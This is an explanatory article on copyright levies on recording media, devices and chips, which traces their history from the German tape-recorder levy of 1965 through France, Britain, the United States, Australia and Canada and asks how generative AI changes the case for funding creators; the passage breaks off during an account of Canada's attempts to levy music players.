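# Levies on computing hardware to fund creators after generative AI

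## What a hardware levy is and what problem it is meant to solve

A hardware levy is a small charge on the sale or import of recording media, devices, computers or chips, whose proceeds go to authors, performers and other creators. The most common form is the private copying levy, which compensates rightsholders for copies that people may lawfully make for themselves, such as a song moved from a purchased CD to a phone. Germany introduced the first one in the 1960s in response to home taping. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) lists 51 countries with such a system, 31 of them in Europe, and puts the proceeds at more than €1 billion a year. CISAC is the international confederation of authors' collecting societies, and its members get part of their income from these levies.

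Hardware levies began with recording equipment and have since spread to general-purpose computers, which have many uses besides copying. According to *The case for copyright levies reform* (2024) by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that represents device makers, buyers in 22 EU countries may now pay a levy on a smartphone, tablet, laptop, printer or games console. Generative AI has revived interest in these levies, although most current proposals would charge AI companies or internet connections instead of devices.

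### One sale, from the importer to the songwriter

In a hypothetical country, the tariff (the published list of levy amounts for each type of device) sets a levy of €10 per phone. An importer that brings in 100,000 phones must pay €1 million to a collecting society, which collects copyright payments for many rightsholders and distributes the money among them. The importer then tries to recover the €1 million by charging shops more, and the shops in turn charge their customers more. If the whole levy is passed on to customers, a €500 phone costs €510.

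The society keeps 10 percent for its costs, which leaves €900,000. Surveys in this country suggest that two thirds of the copies people make on their phones are of music and one third are of films, so €600,000 goes to music. Songwriters and their publishers get half of that, or €300,000, while performers and record producers get a quarter each. Nobody knows whose songs are on which phones, so the society divides the songwriters' share according to what each songwriter earned from streaming and broadcasting. A songwriter with one thousandth of those earnings gets one thousandth of the share, or €300.

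France has a real system of this kind, with more stages. *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée* (Alaoui, Maréchal and colleagues, 2022), a report by government inspectors to the French Parliament, traces the money through it. In 2021, makers and importers paid €295.7 million to a single society, Copie France. Sound recordings accounted for 53 percent and film and television for 30 percent, while written works and still images split the rest equally. For sound recordings, France uses the same split as the invented example, one half and two quarters. For video, authors, performers and producers get a third each, and for text and images, authors and publishers get half each.

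Copie France passes the money to other societies, some of which pass it on again, and each one deducts its costs. Societies that publish the share they deduct generally keep between 6 and 15 percent. The societies must also spend a quarter of what they receive on new work, live performance, the training of artists and arts education. In the invented country, that rule would cut the songwriter's €300 to €225.

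Most of the French societies divide what remains in proportion to the other royalties their members earn, though some that represent writers and visual artists pay part of it as a flat sum. The resulting payments are very unequal. About 200,000 authors and performers received levy money in 2020, with an average payment of €600 and a median of €80. At SACEM, the society for songwriters and composers, half of the recipients got €20 or less, while the top 1 percent averaged about €26,000. Alaoui and colleagues found that for most authors and performers the levy made up more than 40 percent of everything they received through these societies, though for many of them that total was very small.

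The phone's buyer has no contact with any of these bodies and pays the same whether they fill the phone with copied albums or holiday photos. As CISAC stresses, the societies distribute the money without monitoring individual users. This avoids surveillance, but it also means that every individual payment is an estimate.

A rightsholder is whoever owns the copyright in a work, often a publisher or record label to which the creator has sold or assigned it. Paying rightsholders is therefore not the same as paying creators, and a fixed share of the levy can matter more to a performer than the levy's size. French law gives performers 25 percent of the levy on sound recordings, while an industry agreement of May 2022 on minimum pay gives them 11 or 13 percent of what a producer receives from a streaming platform. The gap is wider for book authors, who get half of the levy on written works but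 an estimated 7 to 15 percent of sales revenue under a typical publishing contract.

### Why the seller pays for copies made at home

Copyright gives the owner of a work control over who may copy it. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), the law behind most European levies, gives authors the right to authorise or prohibit any reproduction of their works, temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. Performers, record and film producers and broadcasters have the same right over their recordings, films and broadcasts. Every copyright system also has exceptions, which are uses that need no permission. Familiar examples are quotation, parody and teaching.

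EU countries may let individuals copy works for private, non-commercial use, on condition that rightsholders receive "fair compensation". The practical argument for this exception to copyright is that a ban would be unenforceable. A record label cannot find out who taped an album for the car without looking into people's homes, and the loss from any one tape is too small to be worth a claim.

Sellers pay the levy because private users are hard to identify and the harm from each copy may be minimal. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave these reasons in *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010), a dispute over a Spanish levy on blank discs and MP3 players. The court said that compensation must reflect the harm that private copying causes to authors, but that governments may charge the businesses that supply the equipment, which can pass the cost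 on to the people who copy. Nobody has to prove that a given buyer copied anything, because the court presumed that someone who buys a device for private use takes full advantage of its functions, including copying.

Any such exception must pass the three-step test, which comes from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and is repeated in the EU directive. The exception must cover a special case rather than copying in general. It must not interfere with the ordinary ways rightsholders make money from a work, and it must not unreasonably harm their interests. Payment matters most to the last condition, because a loss that would be unreasonable without compensation may be acceptable with it.

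The private copying exception covers only copies from lawful sources, so the levy is not a fee for piracy, although buyers often think it is. The French tariff calculation is supposed to exclude pirated files.

### Compensation or earmarked tax

Advocates of levies often combine two different arguments. The compensation argument is that private copying costs rightsholders money and the levy repays them. The other is that a levy is an earmarked tax, meaning that the law reserves its revenue for a single purpose, in this case supporting culture. This second argument does not depend on proof that copying causes harm.

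Who should pay depends on whether the levy is compensation or an earmarked tax. If it is compensation, the people who copy should pay, so a hospital that buys 1,000 phones for its nurses should owe nothing. The Court of Justice held in the Spanish case that a levy on equipment clearly reserved for uses other than private copying is incompatible with EU law. Levies on copiers and printers are a partial exception because they often pay for copying inside companies and schools as well, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Exempting professional buyers is hard in practice. Alaoui and colleagues estimated that French exemptions and refunds reached only about 7 percent of the phones and 11 percent of the tablets sold to professional customers in 2021. Under an earmarked tax, the hospital pays like everyone else, and the legislature looks for a charge that is broad,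 cheap to collect and hard to avoid.

The purpose of a levy also determines its size. If people in the invented country moved to streaming and copied half as many songs and films, a compensatory levy of €10 should fall to about €5. If they stopped copying, it should fall to zero. An earmarked tax could stay at €10 for as long as the legislature wanted to spend €1 million on music and film. In April 2026 the Court of Justice applied the compensation argument strictly, holding that songs and films saved for offline use inside a streaming app are not private copies. *Streaming Without Copying*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the ruling, explains the court's reasoning that rightsholders suffer no harm that needs compensation when they license the copy and keep technical control over it.

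Harm is difficult to measure, however, and the French method shows how much bargaining goes into the figure. A polling firm asks a sample of device owners how many files they copied in the past six months. A commission of rightsholders, manufacturers and consumer groups removes the copies from unlawful sources and values each remaining copy at 15 percent of what rightsholders would have earned from a licensed equivalent. In symbols, the tariff is

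(R × V ÷ C − A) × K

where R is the value of a copy, V the average number of lawful copies, C the average storage capacity of the device, A a discount and K a correction for the fact that copying does not rise in step with storage. The 15 percent came out of a negotiation in 2001 and has not changed since. The value of a copied film still rested in 2022 on the 2010 prices of DVDs, Blu-ray discs and cinema tickets. The results are so high that the commission then negotiates a discount, 55 percent on average, and the inspectors concluded that this discount does more than the calculation to determine the final tariff.

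Official descriptions of the levy do little to separate the two arguments. French law treats it as a private payment of the same kind as copyright royalties, not as a tax or duty. Yet a quarter of the money goes to festivals, training and similar projects, as one would expect of a culture tax. CISAC counts more than 20 countries whose laws direct part of the proceeds to social and cultural purposes. The Court of Justice accepted the practice in 2013 as indirect payment to rightsholders, provided that the money is open to them without discrimination. That answer is legally workable, but buyers who have been told that the levy repays musicians for copied songs may still wonder why it also funds theatre workshops.

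### What generative AI changes

To train a generative model, a developer collects a huge amount of text, images or recordings, copies it onto its servers and uses it to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model produces. Many of those works are under copyright, and whether developers need permission to use them is disputed. American companies invoke fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case. In Europe the dispute is largely about the text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for automated analysis without permission, under set conditions.

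A few identifiable companies therefore do the copying. The main reason for charging device sellers was that nobody could find the people making the copies, and that reason no longer applies. Rightsholders can sue an AI company or sell it a licence, and a government can charge it directly. The law professors Pasquale and Sun, in *Consent and Compensation*, propose a levy on AI providers to pay the owners of works used without a licence, and a procedure for removing the works of owners who object. The levy would pay copyright owners, and Pasquale and Sun acknowledge that many creators have transferred their copyrights to someone else.

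The possible harm also differs, because a taped album may replace a sale of that album, while a model's output may compete with human work in general. Pasquale and Sun fear that cheap AI content will push the value of much creative labour below what people can live on. Someone who generates background music for an advertisement may copy no particular song and still leave a composer without a commission, whether or not the developer trained on her music. Compensation for copying is a poor fit for this loss because the number of copies made in training does not measure it. An earmarked tax could cover the loss without that count, but its supporters would have to persuade voters that culture deserves the money.

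Deciding whom to pay is also difficult, because training blends the influence of millions of works into one set of parameters. Except when a model reproduces a work almost exactly, no one can reliably trace an output to the works behind it. Private copying levies have always worked without tracing, by using streaming and broadcasting royalties as a proxy for what people copy. This is plausible for home copying, because people tend to copy what they also listen to. It is much less clear that a song's popularity indicates its contribution to a model, which may have learned as much from an obscure recording as from a hit.

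A government that wanted to raise money for creators in response to AI could collect it in four places.

| Point of collection | Who hands over the money | What the charge could depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Makers and importers of phones, computers or AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models | Number, type or price of devices sold |
| Connection | Broadband and mobile operators | Number or price of subscriptions |
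| AI company | Firms that offer generative AI | Revenue or volume of output |
| Training run | Developers, at the time they train a model | Computing power used or works copied |

Device levies, connection levies, and charges on AI companies' revenue or on training would reach different people. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on a home computer would contribute through a device levy but not through a charge on AI companies' revenue. Someone who never uses generative AI would still contribute through a device or connection levy. A charge on training would be due before the model had earned anything, and a country could collect it only from developers under its jurisdiction.

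## The first levies on tape recorders and cassettes, 1955 to 1993

Germany adopted the first hardware levy in 1965, after composers had spent fifteen years trying to collect money directly from the owners of tape recorders. The recorders reached German shops in the early 1950s. Manufacturers fitted them with separate inputs for a radio and a record player, and Grundig advertised one of its models as ideal for taping favourite tunes from the radio. Until then only broadcasters and record companies had used such machines, and composers could negotiate with each of them. Anyone who could afford a recorder could now build a music collection without buying records.

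### GEMA and the German courts

Erich Schulze, the head of GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, proposed in 1950 that everyone who owned a tape recorder should pay for a licence to tape music at home. GEMA charged 10 German marks (DM 10) a year, and later DM 12. Bernt Hugenholtz describes a hostile reception in his chapter of Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012). Clubs of amateur "sound hunters" used their machines to record birdsong and engine noise, and had little reason to pay composers for that. Critics pointed out that a violinist can infringe copyright too, yet nobody needed a licence to own a violin. The most serious objection concerned privacy, because GEMA could enforce the licence only by finding out what people did at home, and the Nazi state had fallen five years earlier.

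Two manufacturers, AEG and Loewe Opta, agreed to pay GEMA a voluntary levy of 1 percent of the production value of each recorder. The magazine *Der Spiegel* guessed in 1953 that they wanted to protect themselves and their customers from lawsuits. Grundig and others refused, arguing that they could not monitor how people used the machines and that the Copyright Act of 1901 allowed copying for personal use anyway.

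GEMA and several record companies sued Grundig and three other manufacturers late in 1952, and the Federal Supreme Court ruled on 18 May 1955. Grundig had a good case on the plain wording of the exception in the 1901 Act, but the court looked at the exception's purpose, which was mainly to let poor musicians copy out sheet music by hand. The legislators of 1901 could not have imagined a machine that let people without any skill make near-perfect copies at home. These copies lasted, could reach other people and replaced record sales. The court also rejected the idea that copyright does not apply inside the home. In its view, authors have a natural right to payment for every use of their work, and they could not live from works meant for enjoyment at home if people could copy them there for free.

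The manufacturers objected that nobody could enforce such a right. The court replied that "the existence of a right cannot depend upon the degree of its enforceability" and left the parties to find a way to collect without inspections. It required Grundig only to warn buyers not to infringe GEMA's rights, because the company had sold a machine suited to infringement and had advertised it for that use. The judges refused to make Grundig obtain a signed promise from each buyer. Grundig then dropped the offending advertisements, which seemed to free it from even the duty to warn, until a further ruling in 1960 required a notice in all its advertising.

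None of this brought in much money. By the mid-1960s Germans had bought about three million tape recorders, but only about 5,000 owners, or one in 600, had taken out a GEMA licence. At DM 12 each, those licences were worth about DM 60,000 a year.

GEMA next asked the courts to make manufacturers obtain buyers' names from wholesalers and shops. One commentator compared the plan to an East German rule that made people identify themselves when they bought a television. The Federal Supreme Court refused on 29 May 1964. GEMA could not have learned much from a name, because many people bought recorders for dictation or for taping sounds in nature, and an owner could always sell the machine or give it away. GEMA would still have had to find out what happened in each home, which the court held was disproportionate given the constitution's protection of the home. *Copyright levies* (Poort, 2013) also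 places this privacy ruling directly before the introduction of the levy.

The judges also made a non-binding suggestion that GEMA might ask recorder manufacturers for a one-time lump sum if it could find no practical way to collect from users. They reasoned that manufacturers could recover the payment through their prices, as record companies and concert organisers already did with the royalties they paid.

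### The 1965 Act and the 1985 reform

A 1962 government draft would still have charged the owners of recorders. Parliament's judiciary committee expected such claims to remain unenforceable and adopted the court's suggestion instead. The new Copyright Act, which came into force on 1 January 1966, allowed home taping and gave authors a claim against the manufacturers.

Article 53 of the Act, printed in English in the journal *Copyright* (1965), described the payment as remuneration for "the opportunity provided to make such reproductions", so nobody had to prove that a particular buyer had taped anything. Importers were liable together with manufacturers, and only collecting societies could bring the claim. Societies and manufacturers had to negotiate the rate, which the Act capped at 5 percent of the manufacturer's proceeds from selling the equipment. That cap covered the claims of all rightsholders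 together, including performers and the producers of records and films. Equipment was exempt if its buyers would probably never use it for home taping.

If a manufacturer sold a recorder for DM 300, rightsholders could therefore get at most DM 15, once. An owner with a GEMA licence would have paid that much in fifteen months, but almost no owners had taken out a licence, and the levy covered almost every recorder sold. The levy raised about DM 4 million in its first year and six times as much in 1978.

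The committee knew that people also used recorders for dictation, but thought it unlikely that a machine suitable for taping music would never be used for it. It left blank tape out of the levy because nobody could tell whether a given tape would hold dictation or music. The manufacturer Uher complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the levy disadvantaged companies whose customers did not use their machines for music. The court dismissed the complaint in 1971, reasoning that manufacturers passed the levy on to buyers and so suffered no unequal treatment. This reasoning did not help buyers who used their recorders only for dictation.

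By the 1980s, falling prices were reducing the percentage levy on each recorder, and the societies and manufacturers kept going to court over the rate, who counted as the manufacturer and how to calculate the proceeds. In 1985 Parliament replaced the percentage with fixed amounts and extended the levy to blank tapes and photocopiers.

| What the 1985 law charged | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audio recorder | DM 2.50 |
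| Video recorder | DM 18 |
| Blank audio tape | DM 0.12 per hour of playing time |
| Blank video tape | DM 0.17 per hour of playing time |
| Photocopier | DM 75 to DM 600, depending on capacity |
| Photocopies made by schools, universities, libraries and copy shops | DM 0.02 per page, or DM 0.05 from approved schoolbooks |

Under these rates, someone who bought an audio recorder and fifty 90-minute cassettes contributed DM 11.50, of which DM 9 came from the cassettes. People who taped more now paid more, which a charge on the recorder alone could not achieve. The legislature had also dropped its earlier objection to charging for tapes that held only dictation.

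Photocopying had followed a similar path. A month after the Grundig ruling, the Federal Supreme Court held that companies could not rely on the personal-use exception when they photocopied. Publishers and German industry agreed on a lump-sum payment in 1958. The 1985 law put a levy on the machine and added the page charge for large-scale copiers, though a political compromise exempted public administration and most businesses from it.

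Fixed amounts lose value through inflation, and Parliament asked the government to report on the rates every three years. The Constitutional Court upheld the tape levy in 1988 because it is hard to collect payment directly from private users. The Court of Justice later gave much the same reason in the Spanish case.

### The spread to France and the rest of Europe

No other country copied the German levy for about fifteen years, although its supporters promoted it abroad from early on. Gerda Krüger-Nieland, one of the judges in the Grundig case, presented the ruling to applause at an international copyright congress in Amsterdam in 1956. When governments met in Stockholm in 1967 to write the three-step test into the Berne Convention, Germany proposed that the test mention payment to authors. The conference rejected the proposal but accepted in its final report that payment can affect whether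 an exception causes unreasonable harm. This gave later levies a basis in international copyright law.

Levies spread once the cassette made taping cheap and easy everywhere. Austria adopted one around 1980, followed by Norway and Sweden, then Finland and Iceland in 1984 and France in 1985. The Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Denmark, Switzerland, Belgium and Greece had joined them by 1994, according to Hugenholtz.

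France passed its levy on 3 July 1985, in a law promoted by the culture minister, Jack Lang. The same law gave French performers and producers rights in their recordings for the first time, and the levy was one of the first sources of income from those rights. Unlike Germany, France charged the levy only on blank media, not on recorders. The legislature left the rates to a commission chaired by a state representative, in which rightsholders held half of the other seats, and manufacturers and consumers a quarter each. In 1986 the commission set the levy at 1.50 francs per hour for audio tape and 2.25 francs per hour for video tape.

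The law also divided the money among authors, performers and producers in the proportions that French societies still use. It reserved a quarter for new work, live performance and training, so the French levy has combined compensation with cultural funding from the start.

*Taxing music tapers*, a New Zealand newspaper article of August 1988, reported that West Germany and France were still the only European Community members collecting a levy on tape. It gave the French levy on a one-hour audio cassette as 37 New Zealand cents, several times the German levy, though German buyers also paid a levy on the recorder. Spain and Portugal had passed levy laws but not yet set rates. The European Commission preferred to let governments choose between levies, technical signals that spoil a copy, and measures against bulk copying for profit.

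The first levies in Norway and Sweden resembled a public tax more than the usual private payment to rightsholders. Sweden later switched to the usual model, and Norway instead paid rightsholders out of the state budget.

### Why Britain and the United States refused

Britain came close to a levy twice. In 1977 a government committee under the judge John Whitford recommended one on the German model, but ministers were not convinced. Meanwhile, taping became part of youth culture. *Home Taping Is Killing Music* (Bottomley, 2015) opens with a 1980 single by Bow Wow Wow. The song is named after the standard lengths of blank cassettes, and its singer boasts of taping records instead of buying them. The article takes its title from the British record industry's slogan against home taping.

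In 1985 the British government proposed a levy, and in 1986 it confirmed the plan in a White Paper, a formal statement of the laws it intended to pass. Tape manufacturers and consumer groups, representing the people who would pay, campaigned against it. Ministers decided that the levy was not worth the dispute and withdrew it before Parliament passed the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The opponents' main argument was that everyone who bought a blank tape would pay, whatever they used it for. People put dictation, family recordings and home computer programs on cassettes, and blind people depended on them for books and letters. German legislators had heard much the same argument but had accepted that a workable system would overcharge some buyers.

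The record industry also failed in the courts. It sued Amstrad, which sold a cheap recorder with two cassette decks that could copy one tape onto another. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Amstrad had not authorised any infringement, because it had no control over what buyers chose to copy. Lord Templeman said that a law so widely ignored ought to be amended or repealed. The 1988 Act let people record broadcasts at home to watch or hear later, but taping a record remained illegal. British rightsholders had a right they could not enforce and no levy to make up for it, roughly the position GEMA had been in before 1965.

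In the United States the dispute was mainly about video. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, and in October 1981 an appeals court ruled for the studios. Millions of households now seemed to be breaking the law whenever they recorded a programme. Some members of Congress proposed legalising home recording without conditions, while Senator Charles Mathias and Representative Don Edwards proposed legalising it in exchange for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Electronics companies and retailers formed the Home Recording Rights Coalition to fight the royalty, which they described as a tax on consumers for something that did the studios no harm.

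Congress waited for the Supreme Court, which ruled for Sony by five votes to four in January 1984. The court held that recording a programme to watch later is fair use, and that the studios had not shown it was likely to harm them. It also held that a company may sell a copying machine that has substantial uses that do not infringe copyright. The ruling took away most of the studios' bargaining power. Before it, electronics companies might have accepted a royalty to avoid a ban on their product, but afterwards they had no reason to. Mathias tried again in 1985 with a bill limited to audio taping, which also failed.

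Hugenholtz points out that the Betamax and Grundig cases had similar facts and opposite outcomes. Grundig also argued that its recorder had an innocent use, as a dictation machine, but the German court found this insufficient because the recorder had radio and record inputs and because of how it was advertised. He thinks one more vote against Sony might well have given the United States a full levy. This is speculation, but the bills were already before Congress, and in 1992 Congress passed a narrow levy on digital audio recording.

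### Australia and the question of what counts as a tax

Australia's Parliament passed a blank-media levy, and the country's highest court struck it down. The Copyright Amendment Act 1989 gave people the right to copy sound recordings at home for private use. In return, sellers had to pay what the Act called a royalty on each blank tape that played for more than 30 minutes, with some exemptions. The Copyright Tribunal was to set one component of the Act's formula for the amount. A collecting society designated by the Attorney-General would receive the payments and distribute them to copyright owners, so the money would never enter the government's accounts.

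The Australian Tape Manufacturers Association and the local companies of BASF and TDK challenged the Act in the High Court. *Ejecting the Blank Tape Levy* (Challis, 1994), a law review note, details their arguments and the court's answers. The companies first argued that Parliament's power over copyright did not cover the levy, since sellers cannot control what people do with tapes. If it did, they said, Parliament could also put a copyright levy on paper because people might copy books onto it. All seven judges rejected this argument. They held that the likely use of the tapes connected the levy closely enough to copyright, even though the payments did not correspond exactly to the copying.

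The companies also argued that the Act took property unfairly from both copyright owners and tape sellers. The judges rejected this as well. Letting people tape at home narrowed the copyright owners' rights, but nobody acquired property from them as a result.

The successful argument was that the levy was a tax. Under section 55 of the Australian constitution, a law that imposes a tax may deal only with taxation, so if the levy was a tax, Parliament should have put it in a separate Act. The rule protects the Senate, which cannot amend tax bills. Without this rule, the lower house could attach other measures to a tax and force the Senate to accept or reject the whole package.

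The court first considered whether the levy was a royalty, and all seven judges agreed that it was not. A royalty is a payment for using a right, and its amount depends on how much the payer takes or how often they use the right. The tape seller had to pay the levy but received no right in return. The seller needed no permission, because selling blank tape had never infringed copyright. The home taper did not need a licence either, because the Act had made home taping lawful.

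The judges split four to three on whether the levy was a tax. Australian courts had long defined a tax, following a 1938 case, as a compulsory payment of money to a public authority for public purposes, enforceable by law and not made in return for services. The levy was compulsory and enforceable, but it went to a private society that would pay it to private copyright owners.

Chief Justice Mason and Justices Brennan, Deane and Gaudron held that it was still a tax. They relied on the court's remark, in a 1988 ruling about an arrival fee for air passengers, that a body collecting a tax need not be public. They added that even if it did have to be, a society that receives compulsory payments for public purposes has a public function. The money did not have to pass through the government's main account either. Payment into that account proves that a charge has a public purpose, but Parliament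 can let another body receive a tax. The majority considered the levy's purpose public because it was Parliament's solution to "a complex problem of public importance", even though the dispute between the companies and the copyright owners might look private.

Because the majority had found that the levy was a tax, the 1989 Act could deal only with taxation. But the Act also created the right to tape at home and set up the system for distributing the money. The judges could not save the scheme by cutting out these other provisions, because the levy made no sense without them. The whole amending Act was therefore invalid, including the right to tape at home.

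Justices Dawson and Toohey thought the majority had stretched the idea of a tax too far. They regarded the collecting society as a private organisation with some powers under the Act, and the levy as compensation to copyright owners for the use of their recordings. The government raised no revenue from the levy. Although it was not strictly a royalty, they found it closer to a licence fee than to a tax. Justice McHugh agreed that it was not a tax. He held that a "public purpose" means a purpose of government, and described the levy as a debt that sellers owed to the society.

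The dissenters described more naturally where the money went, but the majority had the stronger point about who paid it, since the tape sellers had done nothing to copyright owners and got nothing from them. The same is true of importers and manufacturers under every private copying levy. Challis agreed that the result followed if the levy was a tax, but warned that the majority's definition could turn many other compulsory payments into taxes.

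Parliament has the power to tax, so even after the ruling it could have imposed the levy in a separate Act that dealt with nothing else. Instead, later in 1993, it re-enacted other parts of the 1989 Act without the levy, so home taping of records was unlawful again and copyright owners still had no practical way to collect payment. The High Court of Australia considered the meaning of "public purposes" again in *Roy Morgan Research Pty Ltd v Commissioner of Taxation* (2011), a dispute over a charge on employers who pay too little into their workers' pensions. The employer argued that the charge could not be a tax because it gave those workers a private benefit. The court upheld it as a tax, though in that case the money did pass through the government's main account.

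## How the United States and Canada kept computers out, 1992 to 2012

The levy that Congress passed in October 1992 covers digital audio recorders and the blank media sold for use in them. Canada adopted a blank-media levy five years later. Neither country applies its levy to computers. American legislators excluded them on purpose, and Canadian courts refused to extend a law about blank media to machines with built-in memory. Income from both levies fell by more than half once people began to keep their music on computers and portable players.

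### The American bargain

Digital Audio Tape (DAT), a cassette format for digital sound, was on sale in Japan and Europe by 1987. Unlike copies on ordinary cassettes, DAT copies could be copied again with almost no loss of quality. American record companies feared losing sales and threatened to sue anyone who sold DAT recorders. Manufacturers kept DAT out of the United States, partly because of that threat and partly because they thought a new format would fail without the record companies' support.

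Record companies and electronics manufacturers compromised in Athens in 1989, when the manufacturers agreed to build a limit on copying into every consumer DAT recorder. The deal gave songwriters and music publishers no money, and the songwriter Sammy Cahn and four publishers sued Sony in 1990. They dropped the case after Sony agreed in July 1991 to support a royalty. The home-taping bills of the 1980s had all failed, but the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 passed the Senate on a voice vote and the House without objection, because the companies that might have fought it had already settled.

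The Audio Home Recording Act let manufacturers sell digital recorders without risking a copyright suit. Rightsholders and performers got a royalty, and record companies got a limit on copying. The Act also protected consumers from copyright suits over non-commercial music recording, including on ordinary cassettes, although cassettes and cassette recorders carried no royalty.

The copying limit was the Serial Copy Management System, a set of codes that a recorder had to read and pass on. The codes indicated whether a recording was under copyright and whether it was an original or a copy. An owner could make any number of digital copies from a purchased CD, but the recorder would not copy those copies. A company that sold recorders without the system risked damages of up to $2,500 per device.

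Stanford's *Chapter 10. Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, an online copy of the Act's early text, gives the royalty as 2 percent of a recorder's transfer price, which is the customs value of an import or the manufacturer's selling price. The minimum was $1 and the maximum $8, or $12 for a unit with more than one recorder. At transfer prices of $40, $300 and $600, the royalty on a single recorder was therefore $1, $6 and $8. From the sixth year, rightsholders could ask for a higher maximum, but only if more than a fifth of payments had reached the existing one, and the increase could not exceed inflation. The royalty on blank media was 3 percent, with no minimum or maximum.

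Importers and manufacturers pay the Copyright Office, which deducts its costs and holds the rest in the Treasury until rightsholders claim it. Two thirds goes to a Sound Recordings Fund and one third to a Musical Works Fund. The Act fixes the shares within each fund, so every $100 divides as follows, with small rounding differences.

| Fund | Recipient | Share of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound Recordings | Record companies | $38.40 |
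| Sound Recordings | Featured artists | $25.60 |
| Sound Recordings | Session musicians | $1.75 |
| Sound Recordings | Session vocalists | $0.92 |
| Musical Works | Music publishers | $16.67 |
| Musical Works | Songwriters | $16.67 |

Record companies and publishers together get 55 percent. If a group's members cannot agree on how to divide their share, officials allocate it according to sales of recordings and, for songwriters and publishers, also airplay.

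### Why computers fell outside the Act

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covers a machine only if its digital recording function is "designed or marketed for the primary purpose" of copying music for private use. A personal computer can copy music, but its manufacturer designs it to store all kinds of programs and data. The Senate committee's report on the bill stated that a typical personal computer would not qualify. For the same reason, the royalty did not apply to a CD burner inside a computer, but it did apply to the same burner sold as a separate device and advertised for music.

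A similar test applied to blank media, which were covered if companies mainly marketed them for copying music or consumers most commonly used them for that. The levy was 3 percent on blank discs labelled for music and zero on blank data discs that could hold the same songs.

The computer industry had insisted on this exclusion. A participant in the negotiations later said in a sworn statement that it was part of a compromise, and that computer companies would have fought the bill without that compromise.

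The courts tested the exclusion when Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, one of the first portable MP3 players. The Rio held about an hour of music, which its owner copied from a computer by cable. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, sued to stop sales because the player lacked the copying limit, and it also demanded the royalty. In 1998 a trial judge refused to halt sales but thought the Act covered the Rio. The judge reasoned that otherwise any recorder could escape the Act if its owner first passed the music through a computer.

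The appeals court ruled for Diamond in June 1999. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, began with the definition of a recorder, which must be able to copy a "digital musical recording" directly or from a transmission such as a radio broadcast. The Act defines a digital musical recording as a physical object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them. A CD fits this definition, but a hard disk does not, because it also contains word processors, calendars and databases, and the Act expressly excludes objects that contain computer programs. The Rio could copy only from a hard disk, so it did not copy a digital musical recording directly.

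The RIAA replied that the Rio could still copy a transmission indirectly, because an owner could record a song from the radio, load it onto a computer and then move it to the player. O'Scannlain rejected this because the Act would then cover copies made from a recorded broadcast but leave people free to record the broadcast itself. He read "indirectly" as referring to copying a record by taping it off the air, which the Rio could not do.

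He accepted that this left the gap the trial judge had feared, and wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". The copying limit would have achieved little anyway. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, so a recorder that followed the system would have labelled them as originals, which other recorders could then copy freely. The Rio could not pass its files to another machine.

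O'Scannlain also compared moving songs to a Rio with recording a television programme to watch later, which the Supreme Court had accepted as fair use in the Betamax case. The comparison mattered to Rio owners because the Act protects digital copying only when it is done with equipment or media the Act covers. The Rio's manufacturer owed no royalty, but its customers had to rely on fair use or on a generous reading of the Act.

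Some companies wanted the Act to cover their devices. When record companies sued the satellite broadcaster XM over receivers that could store songs, XM argued that the receivers were digital audio recorders. A New York judge agreed because the receivers recorded from a transmission without a computer. Samsung and Pioneer, which made the receivers, were therefore immune as long as they paid the royalty, but XM was not immune.

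The royalty never raised much. The Copyright Office's receipts peaked at $5.2 million in 2000, less than two cents per American, and had fallen to about $2.4 million by 2005. Falling prices probably contributed, because the royalty was mostly a percentage of the price. But Americans were still copying music on computers, MP3 players and data discs, and the royalty applied to almost none of these.

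### Canada's levy on blank media

Canada's Parliament legalised private copying of recorded music in 1997 and put a levy on blank media in return. The law came into force in 1998, and the levy applies to any recording medium, "regardless of its material form", of a kind that consumers ordinarily use to copy music. Manufacturers and importers pay the Canadian Private Copying Collective, which represents songwriters, performers, publishers and record companies through their own societies. The Copyright Board, a public tribunal, sets the rates after a hearing. It issued its first tariff in December 1999. The first two sets of rates are below. All amounts from here on are in Canadian dollars.

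| Medium | First tariff | 2001 to 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Audio cassette of 40 minutes or more | 23.3¢ | 29¢ |
| Ordinary recordable CD | 5.2¢ | 21¢ |
| Recordable CD sold for music, or MiniDisc | 60.8¢ | 77¢ |

The words "ordinarily use" made the Canadian levy much broader than the American one. Canadians copied a lot of music onto ordinary data discs, so the levy applied to those too. By 2008 every recordable CD carried the same 29¢ levy. People who used the discs for computer backups also paid it, but the Copyright Board of Canada said it had lowered the rate to allow for such uses. The levy brought rightsholders $27.6 million in 2008, or about 80 cents per Canadian.

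The collective tried to spare businesses and others who did not copy music by letting them register and buy discs without the levy. The Board held that this scheme had no legal basis, because the law exempted only exports and sales to organisations for people with perceptual disabilities. In *CPCC v. CSMA* (2004), the Federal Court of Appeal let the collective keep waiving payments but agreed that the Board could ignore the scheme when it set rates. The collective therefore had to bear the cost of every exemption.

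Retailers argued in the same case that the levy was a tax. A Canadian tax must begin with a special motion in the House of Commons, and the levy had not. The court accepted that the levy resembled a tax because it was compulsory, Parliament had authorised it, a public body set it, and it served a public purpose. But the court upheld it as a regulatory charge because it belonged to a detailed scheme for private copying, its rates depended on how much copying took place, and the companies that paid it had supplied the means to copy. Australia's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about a similar levy.

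### The failed attempts to charge music players

In 2002 the collective applied for a levy of $21 per gigabyte on hard drives built into music players. Storage soon became so cheap that the proposal looked absurd. The blog Excess Copyright (2011) correctly calculated that the same rate would have added $3,360 to a 160-gigabyte iPod that sold for about $270. The blog's author had represented the Retail Council of Canada against the levy in court.

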